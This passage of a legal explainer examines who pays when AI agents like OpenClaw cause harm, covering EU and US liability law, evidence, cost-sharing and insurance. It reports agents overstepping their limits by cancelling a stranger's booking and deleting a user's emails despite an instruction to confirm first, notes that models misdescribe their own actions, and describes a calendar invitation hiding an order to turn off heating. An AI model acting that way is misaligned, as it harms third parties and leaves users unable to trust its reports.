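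The summaries carried the heading "Overview with AI" and a menu with information about the source, but the court found no indication in them that the content might be unreliable. A prominent warning might therefore have changed the outcome, but the court did not decide this. The comparison with headlines suggests that a general warning wouldn't have been enough.

In the United States, a warning helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge ruled against a radio host after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. One of the judge's reasons was that OpenAI had warned users about errors, so a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. The host had agreed to nothing and the warning didn't waive his rights, but it mattered because defamation depends on how readers understand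 a statement.

That reasoning can't easily be extended to agents that act. A reader can check a false summary before believing it, but nobody can check a cancelled booking before it happens unless the agent asks first. A warning to Andrew couldn't have changed how the cancellation affected the stranger. If a company sells an agent to work unattended overnight, telling users to check everything it does also contradicts the product's purpose, much as it did for Google.

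The Munich decision is also limited because it was an interim injunction, which under German law doesn't require fault, whereas a damages claim generally would. Nor is it settled. Google called the ruling "not yet final", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that the company would appeal. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public now "owns what that system says". That conclusion is broader than one regional court's interim ruling can support, although he also cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that point the same way.

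The Hamm case is closer to what a small business might do with OpenClaw. A chatbot on a medical practice's website gave patients false information, and a consumer association sued the company behind the site. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the appeal court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the decision isn't final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. If it stands, a clinic that lets an OpenClaw agent answer patients will be responsible for false advertising claims the agent makes. The clinic can't rely on the MIT licence against its patients, although the maintainers can try to rely on it if the clinic sues them.

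Schneier argues that a company shouldn't be able to honour its AI's statements when it wants to and disavow them when it doesn't. He wants the law to treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Under that rule, the company would be responsible for a finished service, but the user would be mostly responsible for a user-configured agent, despite often being the person least able to negotiate the terms.

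### The AI LEAD Act's limits on waivers

If Congress passed the AI LEAD Act, it would override many of these clauses. Under section 201 of the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a developer could not use a contract with a deployer, or its terms and conditions, to:

- waive any right;
- rule out any forum or procedure, such as a lawsuit in court;
- unreasonably limit liability under the Act or state law.

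A court would have to ignore any such wording. The same restrictions would apply to a deployer's own terms. The bill counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so it would cover some losses that the EU directive leaves out. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, even for personal purposes, so a private OpenClaw user could challenge a provider's $100 cap. The provider could argue that its cap was reasonable, since the bill prohibits only unreasonable limits and doesn't define which limits are unreasonable.

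The bill makes no exception for free software. It defines a developer as anyone who designs or codes an AI system for their own use or someone else's, which would include OpenClaw's maintainers and probably many people who write skills. The phrase "terms and conditions relevant to a covered product" is broad enough to cover a licence, though developers might object that a licence isn't a contract. The MIT licence excludes all liability, which looks unreasonable for a commercial product but much less so for software a hobbyist gives away. Read literally, the bill would even let someone sue a volunteer for including the prohibited wording. Congress could avoid that by exempting non-commercial projects, as the EU did, but OpenClaw's users would then lose the bill's protection.

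Section 201 doesn't mention indemnities, but another section lets a deployer recover from the developer what it had to pay for harm the developer caused. An indemnity that made the user bear that cost would cancel this right, so a court would have good reason not to enforce it.

The AI LEAD Act would apply to existing terms of service. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, it would cover every lawsuit begun after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. Companies would probably challenge that in court, since they set their prices on the assumption that their liability caps were valid.

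## Recoverable losses, proof and sharing the bill

Someone who is liable for an agent's mistake still pays for only some kinds of loss. Agents rarely injure people physically. They more often lose a booking, buy the wrong thing, delete files or publish something untrue, and the rules on defective products don't cover most of these losses.

### Losses under the Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's directive compensates only human beings, so a company can't use it to claim for a flooded office. Individuals can claim for some losses and not others:

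| Loss | Can an individual claim? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury | Yes, including psychological harm that a doctor has certified |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work; never for the defective product itself |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the owner uses the data for work, even partly |
| Purely financial loss | No |
| Leaked data or discrimination | No |

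Data gets less protection than objects. Suppose the burst pipe ruins a laptop that a freelancer uses at work and at home. It held invoices, holiday photographs, and an address book of friends and clients. She can claim for the laptop and the photographs, but not for the invoices or the address book. It is unclear how a court would treat an inbox that mixes private and work emails. A single work email could defeat the claim if the whole inbox counts as one set of data, but the owner could claim for the private emails if each message counts separately.

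Financial loss is recoverable when it follows from damage the directive covers. The guest can claim medical costs and lost wages, and compensation for pain if national law provides it. If a health insurer paid for the operation, it can take over that part of the claim.

Under recital 20, losing files does not automatically count as a material loss if the owner can restore them free of charge, for instance from a backup. If Summer Yue could have recovered her emails from a deleted-items folder, she would have had little to claim. The family in the heating case could claim the price of a new drive and a laboratory's fee for trying to rescue the photographs. German law compensates non-material loss only where a statute provides for it, mainly after physical injury, so a German family would get nothing for the photographs' sentimental value.

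The 1985 directive excluded the first €500 of property damage, and the new one has no such minimum. An injured person must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market.

### The American economic loss rule

American courts generally refuse damages in tort for purely financial loss caused by carelessness or a defective product. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the turbines of several supertankers broke down and damaged only themselves. The Supreme Court held that the companies operating the ships had no product liability claim, because contract law covers losses that arise only from a product failing to work as its buyer expected. That was a maritime case, but most states have a similar rule.

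The rule also bars claims by outsiders whose only loss is financial. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak lasting months drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles, and local businesses lost their customers. California's supreme court refused to compensate the businesses because they had suffered no injury or property damage. A café that lost trade because someone's agent cancelled a block of bookings at the gym next door would face the same objection.

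Exceptions include some professional advice and certain close relationships between the parties. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the same court let a restaurant sue a contractor for business lost because of late building work, although the contractor's agreement was with the landlord. An agent's user rarely has so close a connection with the people the agent affects.

American law is less settled on data than the new European rules, because American courts disagree about whether deleting a file damages property. Businesses are better protected under American law, which lets them sue in tort when a defective product damages their other property.

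### Other routes to compensation

Many typical harms therefore need a different legal basis:

| Harm | Main route in the EU | Main route in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Lost booking | Contract with the business that accepted the booking | The same |
| Unwanted purchase | Right to withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days | The shop's returns policy, or contract law on mistakes |
| Money stolen from an account | Refund from the bank | Refund from the bank, for consumer accounts |
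| Leaked messages | Data protection law | Privacy law or contract |
| Damaged reputation | Defamation and data protection law | Defamation law |
| Destroyed work files | Contract, or national negligence law | Contract, or sometimes negligence |

The stranger in the gym case has a contract with the gym and could ask it to restore the lost place. That is probably more useful than suing anyone, since damages for one missed class would be tiny.

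The right to withdraw from online purchases doesn't cover hotel rooms or event tickets for a fixed date, which are the kind of thing people ask agents to book. If the user gave the agent the card details and permission to spend, the payment was probably authorised, so a bank refund is unlikely to help either.

In the skill case, the user did not authorise the thief's payments. EU law generally limits the customer's share of such losses to €50, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank might argue that giving an agent every password was grossly negligent. That argument seems too harsh for a user who installed a skill that had passed a security scan, but much more plausible for one who had dismissed a specific warning about stolen passwords.

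The clients whose messages appeared online can claim compensation under the GDPR. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a claimant must prove actual damage, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. In a 2024 case about data copied from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for mere loss of control over personal data. At that rate, forty clients would receive €4,000 in total, though publishing confidential messages should justify a higher award.

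If an agent publishes a false accusation, the person accused can sue for defamation. An American public figure must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A user who never read the post didn't know it was false, so the public figure would have to argue that letting an agent publish unread accusations is reckless.

### Evidence

Even when the law covers a loss, the guest must prove what went wrong. Li, writing for actuaries, finds agents difficult because their audit trail is thin and their behaviour is nondeterministic, meaning that the same instruction can produce different actions on different occasions.

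OpenClaw runs on the user's own device, as Willison (2026) notes, so the user holds much of the evidence. The rest is scattered:

| Record | Who normally has it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | The user and the chat service | What the user asked for |
| Record of the agent's commands | The user | What the agent did |
| Settings, memory and installed skills | The user | What the agent could do, and with which version |
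| Requests to an online model and its answers | The model provider, for a limited time | What information the model had |
| Device or website logs | The thermostat's maker or the website's operator | When the action took effect |

In the gym case, the public record consists of the agent's own messages, including "bad news — I can't add them back", which Engadget quotes. Models sometimes misdescribe what they have done, so the booking system's server log would be better evidence. It might also settle whether the removal came before or after Andrew's question. In the inbox case, the most useful record would be the last request to the model before the deletions began. It would show whether the framework had dropped Yue's instruction to confirm first, or the model had received it and ignored it.

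A home user may delete these records, lose them in an update, or never have switched on detailed logging. The user may also have a reason to delete them, because they could prove the user's carelessness. Someone planning to sue should therefore ask everyone involved, as soon as possible, to preserve their records.

### Disclosure and presumptions

Article 9 of the directive requires the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds once the guest has presented enough to make the claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who attends a hearing. It can also require a company to compile new documents from its records and present them in an understandable form, rather than simply hand over a million lines of log entries.

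The article applies between the parties to a product liability claim. If the guest sues only the company that sold the framework, the directive gives no right to the records on the user's computer, because recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. German courts can order third parties to produce documents, with exceptions, and American litigants can use a subpoena. Defendants can demand evidence too, so if Yue sued a company over her inbox, the company could ask for her logs.

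Article 10 contains presumptions in the claimant's favour, which the defendant can try to disprove:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose evidence as ordered | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | Causation |
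| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two the claimant has shown to be likely |

The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that turns off the heating during a frost looks similar, but the company could argue that the agent was following an instruction to save money. The last presumption in the table is more promising for claimants. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of difficulty, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too hard.

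A hypothetical test shows how much this could matter. Suppose an expert recreates the freezing night 1,000 times with the company's framework, and the agent turns the heating off 40 times. With a corrected version of the framework, it does so 10 times. The share of shut-offs attributable to the defect is (40 − 10) ÷ 40, or 75%. An American court, which normally requires a probability above 50%, could accept that. A German court ordinarily demands near certainty, so 75% might not be enough without the presumption, which requires the guest to show only that the defect was a likely cause.

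The test is worthless unless the expert knows the original instruction, the skill's version and what was in the agent's memory. The presumption is much less helpful when the parts come from different suppliers. If the framework, the model, the skill and the user's instruction are equally plausible causes, each has a probability of 25%, and the guest can't show that any one of them probably caused the harm.

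Some courts relax the rules on proving causation when several people were at fault and one of them must have caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the claimant's direction and one pellet hit his eye. California's supreme court made each hunter liable unless he could prove that the pellet wasn't his. The German Civil Code has a comparable rule. But both hunters had been careless, whereas the guest may not know whether the model's provider or the skill's author did anything wrong.

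### Joint liability and recourse

When two or more businesses are liable under the directive for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. The guest can claim the whole sum from any one of them, and that business can then seek a share from the others. A private user is not liable under the directive, but when a user's negligence and a company's defective product cause one injury, national law usually makes the user and the company jointly and severally liable too.

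The exception for small software firms, whose customers can agree by contract to give up recourse, covers only firms that were small when they released the software. The EU defines a small firm as one with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting linked companies. If a thermostat maker pays €60,000 for an accident caused entirely by such a firm's component, it can recover that sum from the firm unless it has waived recourse, in which case it bears the whole cost. The exception rarely matters for an agent assembled at home, because no manufacturer has built the parts into a product.

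The fault of the injured person, or of anyone they are responsible for, can reduce or eliminate the compensation. If the guest had seen the water and run down the stairs anyway, a court might deduct 10%. The user's carelessness can likewise reduce the user's own claim for the family photographs, but if the photographs belonged to the user's sister, it shouldn't reduce hers, because she isn't responsible for the user.

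Most American states also reduce damages for the claimant's fault, and many award nothing once that fault reaches 50% or 51%. A few still reject a negligence claim if the claimant was even slightly careless. They include North Carolina, where Chris Boyd's agent sent its 500 messages.

Under Article 13, a third party's act doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective product owes. In the example of the calendar invitation with a hidden order to turn off the heating, a court might consider the attacker 90% to blame. If weak security made the agent defective, the company would still owe the guest the full €60,000 rather than €6,000.

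The rule may look unfair to the company, but if companies could subtract the attacker's share, those that failed to keep attackers out would pay least for the most malicious attacks. The guest also has little chance of finding the attacker. Under the rule, the company bears the risk that the attacker is never caught, though it can still try to recover the money from the attacker under national law.

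### Dividing a €60,000 loss

In this example, the guest's loss is €60,000, with €45,000 for medical costs and lost wages and €15,000 for pain and suffering. A company sold the framework, which was defective. The model was also defective, and the user carelessly set no minimum temperature. A court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the user, 30% to the framework company and 20% to the model provider. The guest was not at fault.

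If everyone can pay, the guest might claim the full €60,000 from the framework company. The company would then recover €30,000 from the user and €12,000 from the model provider, leaving its own share of €18,000.

If the user has no money or insurance, the guest still receives €60,000. Under German law, the remaining debtors cover the user's €30,000 in proportion to their original shares. Those were in the ratio 3 to 2, so the framework company pays another €18,000 and the model provider another €12,000.

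| | Everyone can pay | User can't pay, joint and several liability | User can't pay, each liable only for its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| User pays | €30,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Framework company pays | €18,000 | €36,000 | €18,000 |
| Model provider pays | €12,000 | €24,000 | €12,000 |
| **Guest receives** | **€60,000** | **€60,000** | **€30,000** |

The right-hand column shows how much the guest depends on joint and several liability. But the rule only helps when someone besides the user is liable. If the framework is the free version of OpenClaw, its maintainers took reasonable care, and the model wasn't defective, then only the user is liable. If that user can't pay, the guest receives nothing under either rule.

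### American states that divide the bill

Many American states have limited joint and several liability or abolished it for most negligence cases. Florida and Arizona generally make each defendant pay only its own percentage of the damages, while Massachusetts keeps the traditional rule. Arizona also lets a jury assign part of the fault to someone who isn't in court, including a criminal, which would reduce what the guest could collect from a careless company after an attack.

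California's rule falls between the two. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but each pays only its own percentage of the compensation for pain and suffering. In the example, with the user unable to pay, the guest would collect all of the €45,000 but only half of the €15,000, for a total of €52,500.

When the other responsible parties can't pay, somebody has to bear their share of the loss. Defenders of proportional liability reasonably object that a company responsible for 20% of an accident shouldn't pay 100% of the bill just because it is the only one with money. But unlike the guest, the model provider contributed to the accident and can insure against the risk or include it in its prices.

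### The AI LEAD Act's division

The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would divide liability differently. It would make a deployer liable as a developer only for substantial modification or intentional misuse, and the user in the heating case did neither by failing to set a minimum temperature. If the developer is before the court and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss a deployer from the lawsuit if the deployer requested it and wasn't otherwise liable under the bill. The user could therefore leave the lawsuit, but the guest might still sue the user for negligence under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

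But if the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account, the deployer "stands in" and is liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. The deployer can seek reimbursement from the developer, including lawyers' fees, but that right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt.

This rule makes sense for a hospital that buys a system from a foreign start-up, because the hospital can check the supplier's finances and insist on insurance. It makes much less sense for a home user, who is also a deployer under the bill. In the skill case, nobody can find the author. If the skill counts as an AI system, as it might under the bill's broad definition, the user could have to pay the clients for all the losses the thief caused. In the heating example, if the framework company went bankrupt, the user would have to pay its share, whereas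 under European law the companies would have to pay a bankrupt user's share.

The bill is also unclear about shared fault. If both developer and deployer contributed to the harm, each may be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally makes each party liable for the whole loss, but the quoted words limit each to its own share, so a court would have to decide which prevails. The bill also has no rule for how a framework company and a model provider should share the cost when both are developers.

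Claimants would have four years to sue under the bill, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The law firm also doubts that traditional product liability fits systems whose learning makes it hard to identify a defect at the time of sale. BillTrack50 (2025) lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, has similar rules on modification and misuse. It would make the developer and deployer jointly and severally liable when both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

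### Home insurance

Whether a private user can pay often depends on insurance. Many households in Germany have private liability insurance. degenia (2026), a German provider, describes its policy as protection against third parties' claims for damage the customer is responsible for. An older set of terms from Deutsche Bank covers injury, property damage and resulting financial losses. The guest's €60,000 claim fits that description, so a user who can't pay it may have insurance that covers it. A lost gym place doesn't fit, though some policies add limited cover for purely financial loss.

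American homeowners' policies also usually cover liability for accidental injury and property damage. Many pay a visitor's medical bills up to a small limit even if nobody was at fault. Policies in both countries commonly exclude business activities, so a user whose agent manages paid holiday lets needs different cover.

Insurers are now introducing AI exclusions for commercial policies, but no standard equivalent appears to exist for home insurance. Users still have reason to check their policies, because an insurer can also refuse a claim under an ordinary exclusion. In one German case, a driver opened his garage door by remote control before he could see it, and the door caused damage. His liability insurer refused to pay because the policy excluded damage from using a car. The insurance ombudswoman disagreed because the danger had come from the door.

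Liability insurance doesn't pay for the user's own losses. Contents insurance may cover the ruined drive, but German policies usually require customers to heat their homes in cold weather, and standard American policies cover frozen pipes only if the owner took reasonable care to keep the heat on. An insurer could therefore ask, like the guest, whether it was careless to let an agent control the heating without a minimum temperature.

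### Business insurance

Businesses have less reason to assume they are insured. Commercial general liability policies typically cover injury or property damage caused by an accident, according to Saxe Doernberger & Vita's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*. Policies that don't mention AI may still cover harm it causes. But Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes standard policy wording for American insurers, now offers three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injury and damage from a company's products and completed work.

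In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, but that nobody yet knew how many would adopt them. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through policies for general liability and professional errors. The insurer Berkley has an even broader "absolute" exclusion for claims against directors and professionals.

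The ISO exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and American courts often read that phrase to require only a loose causal connection. Suppose a hotel's agent turns off the heating, a pipe freezes and bursts, and a guest slips on the wet staircase. A fall like this is a routine insurance claim, but the exclusion could leave the hotel uninsured because an AI model was involved several steps earlier. If a faulty skill written in ordinary code had misreported the temperature, the hotel could argue that the harm arose from the skill rather than the model. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new exclusions.

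Cyber insurers have moved the other way. Leading ones now state that a security failure caused by AI is still a security failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. That would help a business whose agent installed a malicious skill. Coverage is less clear when nobody breaks in and the agent misuses access the business gave it. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reported in August that companies were still working out whether an autonomous AI system fits their policies' definition of an attacker.

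Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures. The brokerage Founder Shield includes "AI malfunction and hallucination" in policies for professional services, covering losses that the technology causes clients, according to The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026). A property firm in the same article tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee but had to buy a special policy instead. A policy that covers a vendor's finished product may not cover an agent that the business configured itself, so a business using OpenClaw should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy does.

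### The four cases compared

The table mainly reflects EU law for software released after the new directive takes effect. It assumes that OpenClaw's maintainers supply the framework free of charge and outside any commercial activity.

| Case | User | Maintainer | Model provider | Security vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gym** (lost place on a waiting list) | Probably owes the stranger nothing; the gym may have a contract claim | Probably nothing | Probably nothing, because the directive doesn't cover this loss | Not involved |
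| **Inbox** (user's deleted emails) | Bears the loss unless a supplier is liable; may owe a client for lost work | Liable only for carelessness, and in Germany perhaps only for gross negligence | Liable if a defect in the model destroyed purely private data | Not involved |
| **Skill** (stolen money, published messages) | May owe the clients compensation under data protection law or contract; may get a refund from the bank | Possibly liable if it runs the registry and ignored convincing evidence | Probably nothing | Possibly liable if it was careless and national law covers the loss; not merely for missing a new threat |
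| **Heating** (guest's broken hip) | Liable if careless, though home insurance may pay | Liable only for carelessness; a company selling the framework would be strictly liable for a defect | Strictly liable if the model itself was defective | Liable only if it carelessly passed a malicious skill that caused the accident |
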